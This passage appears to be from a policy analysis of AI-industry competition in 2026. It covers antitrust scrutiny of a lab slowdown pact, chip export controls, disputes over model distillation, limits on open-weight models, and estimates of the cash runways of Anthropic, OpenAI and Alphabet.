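*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the labs invented their safety concerns.

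Of these statements, Lehane's probably helps the plaintiffs most, because it confirms direct contact between competitors. But competitors can discuss slowing down without agreeing to do it, and none of the statements shows that a lab released a model later than it otherwise would have.

#### Exemptions, guidance and laws

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A waiver limited to safety conversations would be much narrower. The broader the exemption, the harder it would be to stop labs from using it to protect their profits.

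The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed antitrust specialists with varied politics. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan. One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. A letter would protect the labs only partially, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

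Felstead would prefer that Congress require labs to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring with their competitors, and legislators would set the limit instead of the companies that profit from it. Amodei's November outline takes this approach, but Felstead considers such a law unlikely in the near term.

### The critics and the replies

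Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they also suggest ways to structure safety talks. This is compatible with most of what the Chamber's experts recommend. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Asking for both is not very suspicious in itself. A lab that wants its rivals to slow down could achieve this through a law or an agreement, and it may seek both because it doubts it will get either.

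Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but describes the September plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". For example, Amodei wants every lab to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government backs them, but an evaluator earning a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at nearby desks would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

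Part of this criticism is too strong. Amodei had already called on governments in his September essay to make other labs accept evaluators, and the November outline would make most of the plan compulsory. The 60-to-90-day wait is also much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has set itself, so the rule would burden Anthropic too. Karpf's point about pay is harder to answer. A law that guarantees evaluators access also needs to specify who employs them, and paying them through a public agency funded by a levy on the labs would probably work better than having the labs pay them directly.

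Sacks has mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This is true, but smaller firms can struggle even in a thriving industry, so the rules could still entrench the leaders. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The same objection applies to the accord that Sacks praised, under which six of the most powerful AI companies meet to set their own standards.

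### What Anthropic has done on its own

Amodei announced in the November essay that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment while continuing smaller-scale research. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

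The AI Futures Project modelled how much time some of these measures would gain. Its estimates are medians and very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, used throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

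Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Even so, a 42-day delay that postpones dangerous capabilities by 3 days is only 7% as long as it appears. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start pretraining with better methods than it would have had in November. The waiting periods are more effective because they delay the use of AI to speed up research.

The pretraining delay is weak evidence that Anthropic puts safety ahead of profit, because it may cost the company little. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news. A one-morning rise can have many causes, but investors evidently did not panic. The pause in general releases could cost more, since it keeps finished products from most customers while competitors keep selling theirs.

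Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while it calls for pacing. Amodei admits to "a real tension", because a leading lab can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A delay that one lab chooses alone raises little antitrust concern, and it gives rivals a chance to gain ground, whereas a cartel protects its members from competition.

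### Signs that separate a safety agreement from a cartel

Outside verification is a good sign, but its form matters because cartels also check whether their members are cheating. Rivals in a cartel want to see one another's output and plans, while a safety agreement only needs an outside evaluator to see them and publish whether each lab has complied. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord as telling each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", so companies appear free to choose their own auditors. Licensed auditors, as in Amodei's November outline, would be more convincing.

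Any lab that meets the safety conditions should be able to join without the approval of existing members. A limit that slows only frontier models passes this test more easily than one that halves every lab's speed, because challengers can still catch up. Even if the rules allow any qualifying lab to join, new labs can be kept out in practice, for example if the members' preferred auditors have no time for new clients.

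The labs should not discuss prices, customers or their plans to buy chips. An official or an independent lawyer could attend the meetings and keep minutes, and outsiders can watch the market. Anthropic and OpenAI both cut their prices in 2026. If all the labs stopped cutting prices soon after agreeing to slow down, regulators would have reason to investigate. The halt in price cuts would not prove collusion, because labs that release better models less often have less need to discount their old ones.

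An agreement also needs an end date. If labs promise to slow down "until it is safe," those that profit from the slowdown could prolong it by finding another risk to study. They could instead agree to slow down for six months, with an extension only if an outside body finds that the danger remains. Anthropic's 60-to-90-day proposal fixes the initial wait but would let a government agency lengthen it substantially, so the law would also need to require the agency to justify each extension.

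An agreement can show all these signs and still raise the labs' profits or fail to make anyone safer. The White House Accord raises few concerns about a cartel mainly because it does not require any lab to slow down.

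## Judging limits on chip exports, model copying and open models

American safety laws mostly spare smaller rivals, but governments can restrict what a rival may buy, copy or publish. Controls on exporting chips to China, action against distillation and limits on releasing open-weight models could all hurt the leading labs' competitors far more than an audit would. There is also a serious security argument for each, and some of the dominant companies would lose from these measures.

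### Chip exports to China

The United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the rules have changed often. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A month later the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sellers must certify, among other things, that there are enough chips for American buyers, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains.

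Chinese companies could still rent better chips in other countries' data centres (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). A new rule closed most of this loophole on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for a training run, that many chips would take about ten years to complete 10²⁶ FLOPs.

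American labs gain from limits on chip exports to China because a shortage of chips holds back Chinese labs that sell similar models more cheaply. The American labs may also get more chips. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and has orders for 120, including 15 from China. If it shares out the chips in proportion to orders, its other customers get 87.5. If exports to China are banned, they get all 100, and Nvidia still sells everything it makes. But if total orders fall to 90, including 15 from China, the ban cuts Nvidia's sales from 90 to 75. The controls therefore cost Nvidia most when demand is weak, as it would be in an investment bust.

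Chips were scarce in 2026. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, and its forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer. The larger danger to Nvidia is long-term. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the controls may give the Chinese market to Huawei and Cambricon. Developers who have written software for Huawei's chips might not return to Nvidia even if Washington lifted the controls.

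Nvidia nevertheless said on 30 November that it would support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers and would make specialist cloud companies verify who uses its chips (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*). This is weak evidence that Nvidia's interests have changed, because its chief executive was about to face questions from Congress and its forecast already left out China.

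Cloud companies lose customers too. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). But the rule also gives American cloud companies an advantage. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. The rule exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster, so Amazon can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. American ownership may be a rough sign of a lower smuggling risk, but exempting any data centre that passed an inspection would guard against smuggling as well, with less harm to competition.

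The government says the November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around limits that protect national security. Dario Amodei goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he credits the controls with a major part of America's lead in AI and urges Congress to tighten them. The theory is sound because training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, but the evidence is harder to interpret. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, compares the two countries' best models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot,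 scored 158.

So most of the narrowing happened after the controls began. But China might have caught up completely without them, and the index compares only the best models, not how many copies of a model each country can run. Enforcement has also been weak, so the past few years are a poor test of strict controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is about a million chips, or thirty times as many as the earlier training run needed.

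Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes China's progress partly to copying American models, and adds that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips. This may be right, but it makes the case for controls hard to disprove, because supporters can take Chinese labs falling behind as evidence that the controls work, and Chinese labs catching up as evidence that they are too loose.

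### The dispute over distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. If the stronger model writes out its reasoning, the weaker one can learn the steps as well as the answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work and use the grades as rewards in further training. None of this requires access to the stronger model's parameters. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the dispute is about copying without permission.

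OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and complained to a House committee a year later. In February 2026 Google reported that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning. Anthropic made the most detailed allegations that month. It said it had found more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba.

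Copying a model's answers is cheap compared with training a model. If each of the 16 million answers had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, which would cost $1.6 million at Fable's July price of $50 per million. That is about 1% of the cost of the $140 million training run in the earlier example, but that run used 33 trillion tokens, about a thousand times as many. A copier still needs the text and the chips for the first stage of training, and saves mainly on the later stages, in which a model learns to reason, program and use tools.

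There is good evidence that the copying took place. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers, and reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. How much the copying helped is much less certain. SCSP calls the counts unverified allegations and notes that benchmark scores cannot distinguish ability gained by copying from ability gained through Chinese engineering.

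The US government has made stronger claims. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

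In a joint advisory that month, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their development. Some of the details are unreliable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, but both came out later that year. They also accuse Moonshot of distilling gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

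China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and said that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Critics also see some hypocrisy, since Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral position but does not excuse the use of thousands of false accounts.

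Anthropic asked for "rapid, coordinated action" by the industry and policymakers, and Congress responded with several bills. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a public list of attackers and allow sanctions and export restrictions against them, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives text protects "closed-source, American-owned" models, so small American labs would benefit along with large ones if they kept their models closed. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks existing law is probably too weak to stop organised copying, but wants the bill changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

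The security argument against copying models is that a copy can have a frontier model's abilities without its safeguards, and foreign armies and intelligence services can then use it. This is plausible, because someone who copies a model's programming ability has no reason to copy its refusals. SCSP also documents Chinese state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. But a lab that develops its own methods can leave out safeguards too, so stopping distillation would mainly delay the danger.

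Defences against copying can hurt innocent customers. The three agencies advise labs to look for new accounts that immediately use the service as much as they can, give suspected copiers subtly altered answers, and share information about them. A start-up that runs thousands of similar tests could look like a copier and receive worse answers without knowing it. If the leading labs shared its name, it might lose access to all their models at once. Labs should therefore notify any customer they restrict and allow an appeal.

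### Contracts that forbid competing models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have contract terms that forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. A shop can use Claude's answers in its customer-service software, for example, but cannot train a competing model on them. If a lab suspects a breach, it can close the account or sue.

These terms work best against companies that an American court can reach and that need to keep their accounts. They do little to stop a Chinese lab that buys access through resellers, which open a new account whenever the American company closes one. A copier can also buy other customers' conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop. The terms probably restrain law-abiding American challengers more than the Chinese labs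 that the public argument is about.

Some protection is reasonable, because free copying leads firms to do too little research, as in Doraszelski's model. But "competing" is broad because the labs sell programming tools, search and office software as well as models, and a start-up that depends on Claude can't easily risk a dispute over its meaning. A ban on large-scale copying alone would protect most of a lab's investment and leave smaller companies free to train specialised models.

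Developers can avoid the labs' terms by generating training data with open-weight models. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). Doing the same with Claude or GPT without permission would probably have broken Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms.

### Why cheap open models threaten the labs' prices

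Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. A closed lab also has to recover its research costs. Fortune compared the prices of several models in July 2026. The last column shows the bill for a customer whose software produces 10 billion tokens a month.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
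| Claude Fable | $50 | $500,000 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $150,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $44,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $8,700 |

A customer that moved only the easiest 70% of its work from Fable to GLM-5.2 would cut its bill by 64%, to $180,800, and Anthropic would lose 70% of its revenue from that customer. DoorDash's technology chief said in July that the food-delivery company similarly gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. The coding start-up Cursor built its own programming model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5. In the Axios article *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said it was growing.

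That was an exaggeration in 2026. Anthropic's revenue kept rising after these customers had adopted Kimi. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was just over $200 million in the spring, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual rate in the third quarter, although this leaves out people who run Kimi on their own computers or rent it from another company. Kimi K3's lower price per token also saves nothing if it needs 3.3 times as many tokens as Fable to finish a task. In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, one analyst said that OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna was better and cheaper than K3.

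As open models improve, a closed lab can charge a high price only for tasks that its newest model does clearly better. Limits on open models would ease this pressure on prices, so closed labs have a commercial reason to want such limits, whether or not they also fear misuse.

### Controlling a model after its release

Amodei wants the release of a dangerous frontier model "blocked or reversed" by government order. A closed lab can comply with either order because its model runs on computers it owns or rents. It can also watch for misuse, ban users and add safeguards. An open developer can delay publication, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, see how they use the model or stop them from removing the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model has the same limit, because an open developer could shut down its own service but other people's copies would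 keep running.

Requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would therefore amount to a ban on open release. Anthropic's proposal would not necessarily require this, because a government could test a model before its release and use its power to reverse a release only against closed developers. The financial thresholds would also exempt most small open developers. Moonshot's revenue is far below $500 million, so the law would cover it only if it spent at least $1 billion on AI research. Even then, an American regulator would struggle to enforce the law in China.

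The same facts also make a strong security case for some limit. A lab can often correct a mistake in a closed model after release, but it cannot recall open weights. In September Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry reported. Outside testers should check the claim, because Anthropic competes with Z.ai. But if criminals began to use a model with that ability after its weights were published, nobody could withdraw it.

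It is less clear how much a national ban on open models would help. If the United States banned only American ones, criminals could still download Chinese ones, and American start-ups would have to choose between Chinese models and those of the closed labs. A ban would be more useful against a model far more dangerous than anything already public. A fairer rule would allow open release unless tests showed that the model added substantially to the harm people could already do. It would also require stricter tests for open release than for closed release, because nobody can reverse an open release. In Gan's model, open publication also improves safety by removing the reward for getting ahead.

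The US government has not consistently favoured closed labs. Its January 2025 export rule controlled the weights of closed models but not open ones, as JD Supra explains, and the November 2026 rule removed that control.

### How the dominant companies' interests differ

The table shows how each limit would probably affect the large companies' profits, inferred from what they sell and own. It does not record what they have asked for.

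| Company | Chip controls | Action against distillation | Limits on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Gain | Gain | Mostly gain |
| Alphabet | Gains as a lab, loses some cloud sales | Gains | Gains as a lab, loses as a host |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Lose Chinese cloud customers, gain on foreign hosts | Gain through their stakes in labs | Mixed |
| Meta | Gains as a lab | Gains only from closed models | Loses when it publishes models |
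| Nvidia | Loses, especially when demand is weak | Little direct effect | Loses |

Meta's interest in open models comes from its advertising business. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that selling access to models was not how Meta made money. Publishing its Llama models cost Meta few sales, let outside programmers improve tools that Meta itself used, and made it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge high prices. If Meta comes to depend on selling a closed model, its interests will become more like those of OpenAI and Google.

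Nvidia gains from open models because the companies that run them need chips. Open models also make Nvidia less dependent on a few giant customers, some of which design their own chips. Its planned purchase of Hugging Face would give it another reason to oppose limits on open release.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers to run open models and don't have to share that revenue with a lab. But customers who switch to a cheaper model may also spend less on the cloud, and all three companies have invested in closed labs. If many businesses moved from Claude to Kimi on Amazon's computers, Amazon would keep them as cloud customers while its stake in Anthropic lost value.

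## How to measure one company's exposure to a bust

An investment bust would hurt Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet very differently. A company's runway, the time until it runs out of cash if investors and lenders give it nothing more, is a much better guide than its size to how long it could last. Outsiders can estimate runway fairly well for Anthropic, which published detailed accounts before its November listing, but only roughly for OpenAI.

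### The calculation in six steps

1. Count the company's cash and the investments it can sell quickly. Leave out any credit it has not yet drawn, because lenders often attach conditions.
2. Find the cash from operations, which is what customers paid minus what the company paid its staff and suppliers, and subtract capital spending. The result can differ greatly from profit.
3. List the purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy compute or equipment in future whether or not the buyer's revenue arrives. Sort them by the year in which payment is due.
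4. Check which contracts the company can cancel, how soon and at what cost.
5. Add the debts that fall due. Companies often repay an old loan with a new one, which may be impossible in a bust.
6. Estimate how much new money the company could raise, then do the calculation without it.

A company's runway is the number of months its cash will last, calculated by dividing its cash by its monthly shortfall (payments minus receipts). A company with $60 billion that receives $4 billion a month and pays out $6 billion has a runway of 30 months. If a company has no shortfall, its runway has no limit.

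The shortfall often changes, so it is safer to calculate the runway year by year. If the same company's payments rise to $9 billion a month after the first year, it will have $36 billion left at that point and lose $5 billion a month. Its total runway is then about 19 months instead of 30.

### Anthropic's cash and share sale

Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) found that, excluding banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger reserves than Anthropic at the end of June.

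The November listing nearly doubled this sum. Anthropic first sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, for $79 billion. The $81.3 billion reported on the first day of trading also included shares sold by existing investors, who received the money for those. The banks then bought another 147 million shares, which raised Anthropic's proceeds to $91.6 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. Seven other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, privately bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price.

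| Source of cash | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash, 30 September | $95.6bn |
| Short-term investments, 30 September | $36.3bn |
| Public share sale, before fees | $91.6bn |
| Private share sale | $26.0bn |
| Total | $249.5bn |

Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, which the total leaves out because the company may not be able to draw all of it. Its credit line from Amazon, for example, becomes available only as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and it expires 30 months after the listing, according to capefearadvisors.

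Anthropic was not using up its cash before the share sale. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion and its capital spending was $482 million (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but that included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Without these and other non-cash charges, Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of about $2.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

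At the third quarter's level of spending, Anthropic had no shortfall, so its runway had no limit. The danger comes from payments it has promised to make later.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, roughly 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. This alarming ratio is not very informative, because it compares nineteen years of payments with one year of revenue. Many homeowners also owe several times their annual income. The timing of the payments matters more than the ratio.

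An amendment on 10 November raised the total slightly, to $900.9 billion. The table uses the amended schedule, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The monthly figures are simple averages.

| Period | Payments due | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $5.9bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $9.8bn |
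| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $2.5bn |

The hardest years are 2028 to 2030. Payments probably rise gradually, so the average is likely too high for 2028 and too low for 2030. The average drops sharply after 2030, but payments will probably be well above it in the early 2030s, when several of the largest contracts are still running.

Three of those contracts are with cloud companies. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If it uses less capacity than it promised to buy from Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaks its terms. With Microsoft, it can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver.

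About $213.8 billion of the total is less binding, because it depends on conditions that have not yet been met or comes with a right to cancel, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot lease the building it needs. Only $4.3 billion of this less binding total falls due before October 2027, so escaping these commitments would save Anthropic little in the first year of a bust.

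The total also excludes the $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that do not fix a dollar amount. Most of this is for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

#### The SpaceX contract

In June, Anthropic's rent to SpaceX was $1.25 billion a month. Under the October terms, it rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, and total payments could reach $120.5 billion by 2029. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, explain that either side can leave with 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic therefore cannot stop paying completely before the end of May 2027.

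The payment schedule seems to count the SpaceX rent only up to these dates. Cape Fear Advisors put the long-term commitments for the year to September 2027 at about $45.8 billion. Adding the $4.3 billion of looser commitments brings the sum to about $50.1 billion, which is about $20 billion less than the schedule's total. That gap is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it left as early as possible. If this inference is right, the schedule is a better guide to what Anthropic would pay in a bust, when it would want to leave, than in a boom, when it would probably stay and pay more.

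### Anthropic's runway on three revenue paths

Suppose that new funding stops completely after the November share sale. The calculation starts on 1 October 2026, with the share sale's proceeds already included, and rests on these assumptions:

- Anthropic makes every payment in the schedule, in equal monthly amounts within each period, and buys no other compute.
- Its other cash costs, such as salaries, stay at the third quarter's $4.6 billion if revenue is flat or falls. This is revenue minus adjusted operating income and the compute bill of $9.9 billion. If revenue grows, these costs grow in proportion.
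- Customers pay on time, and no large debts fall due.
- Anthropic pays no tax and earns no interest. Interest at 4% would add about $10 billion in the first year, so this makes the estimates somewhat pessimistic.

On the growth path, revenue rises $5.4 billion every quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters. On the last path, it immediately falls 30% and never recovers.

| Revenue | First-year result | Monthly shortfall from October 2027 | Cash runs out | Without the share sale |
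|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by $5.4bn a quarter | $17.9bn surplus | None | Not by 2030 | Not by 2030 |
| Stays at $17bn a quarter | $21.4bn shortfall | $5.7bn | About the start of 2031 | May 2029 |
| Falls 30% | $41.7bn shortfall | $7.4bn | Early 2030 | October 2028 |

For example, a 30% fall in revenue would leave Anthropic with $47.5 billion a year. In the first year it would spend $70.7 billion on compute and $18.5 billion on everything else, so its cash would drop by $41.7 billion to $207.8 billion. From October 2027 it would lose about $7.4 billion a month, and the remaining cash would last another 28 months. Its cash would therefore last 40 months in total, including 16 months funded by the share sale.

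So a halt in funding would not quickly bankrupt Anthropic, even if its revenue fell too, although the $900 billion total gives the opposite impression. This fits what Dario Amodei told a New York Times conference in December 2025: Anthropic plans its capacity around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, one that it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

However, Anthropic is relying on growth, because it has in effect ordered enough compute for a company almost twice its present size. On the growth path, first-year revenue is $122 billion and scheduled compute payments take 58% of it, the same share as in the third quarter. If Anthropic also kept its SpaceX capacity for the whole year, the extra rent of around $15 billion would use up most of the surplus. Williams concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for Anthropic to recoup its spending commitments.

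#### How far the estimates could be wrong

A 30% fall in revenue may be too mild for a bust. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from services that customers pay for as they use them, and most of those customers could cut their use much faster than Anthropic could cut its bills. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) focuses on this mismatch. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers that broke its usage rules, so it could lose some sales by enforcing those rules. If revenue fell by 60%, Anthropic's cash would last until about June 2029.

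If Anthropic's revenue fell 30%, halving its spending on everything except compute would extend its runway by only about five months.

Cancelling compute contracts would make a much bigger difference. If the looser commitments are spread over the years like the others, about $96 billion of them would fall due between October 2027 and the end of 2030. If Anthropic escaped all of these payments, it would still have about $17 billion in cash at the end of 2030 after a 30% fall in revenue. If it instead had to take the extra chips from Google as well, its cash would run out in early 2030 even with flat revenue, about a year sooner than in the table.

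Suppliers may also deliver late, which would postpone Anthropic's payments but leave it with less compute to sell. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, warns that a lab facing such delays has to limit its customers' use or buy scarcer, more expensive compute elsewhere. This is a serious problem in a boom, but in a bust a delay might help Anthropic by postponing payments for compute it might not need.

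A company can also get into trouble long before its cash reaches zero. If its reserves fell from $250 billion to $50 billion, suppliers might demand payment in advance and business customers might look for a safer provider. The dates in the table are therefore closer to Anthropic's deadline for renegotiating its contracts than to a forecast of when trouble would start.

A company's ability to raise new money is the part of the calculation that changes fastest. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that price, it could raise $50 billion by issuing new shares equal to 3% of its existing shares. If its value fell by 80%, raising the same sum would require new shares equal to 14%, assuming anyone was willing to buy them.

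### OpenAI's runway

OpenAI is private and does not publish full accounts, so its runway is much less certain. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. It has since sought more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, while holding off on going public until 2027.

Its operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter is equivalent to a shortfall of about $3.6 billion a month. This is only a rough guide because the loss probably includes some non-cash costs, such as shares given to employees, and leaves out capital spending. If OpenAI had $100 billion in cash, it would have these runways with its costs unchanged:

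| Quarterly revenue | Quarterly loss | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 30%, to $13bn | $7.9bn | 38 months |
| Stays at $10bn | $10.9bn | 28 months |
| Falls 30%, to $7bn | $13.9bn | 22 months |

The $100 billion is an assumption. If revenue is flat, each $10 billion above or below that changes the runway in the table by nearly three months.

These figures are optimistic because they ignore any increase in OpenAI's compute bills. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. That total included plans as well as binding contracts, so OpenAI may not have to pay all of it. But if only a quarter were binding, OpenAI would still owe an average of almost $44 billion a year, more than four times its third-quarter revenue.

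OpenAI is therefore probably more exposed than Anthropic. Anthropic could operate for years on money it has already raised, and it loses money only if its revenue stops growing. OpenAI already needs about $44 billion a year to cover its current losses. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that means selling new shares equal to about 3.5% of the company each year, which investors have been willing to buy, but at $250 billion the share would rise to 17%.

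OpenAI could reduce its losses by training fewer models, delaying data centres or showing more advertising to its free users. The first two would work only if its contracts allow them, and a lab that trains fewer models may soon have a worse product than its rivals.

### Why a platform can cut back

Alphabet's free cash flow is negative too, but its position is much safer because it can close most of the gap by building less. A simple runway calculation, which measures how long its cash could cover the gap, would therefore be misleading.

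Alphabet earned $40.6 billion in operating income in the third quarter. If it pays 20% of that in tax, it keeps about $32 billion, or $130 billion a year at that rate. It could therefore stop depending on outside money by cutting its capital spending from about $200 billion a year, the plan for 2026, to $130 billion, a reduction of 35%. The necessary cut is probably smaller, because operating income is what remains after depreciation, an accounting charge that spreads the cost of existing data centres over the years they are in use but does not use any cash.

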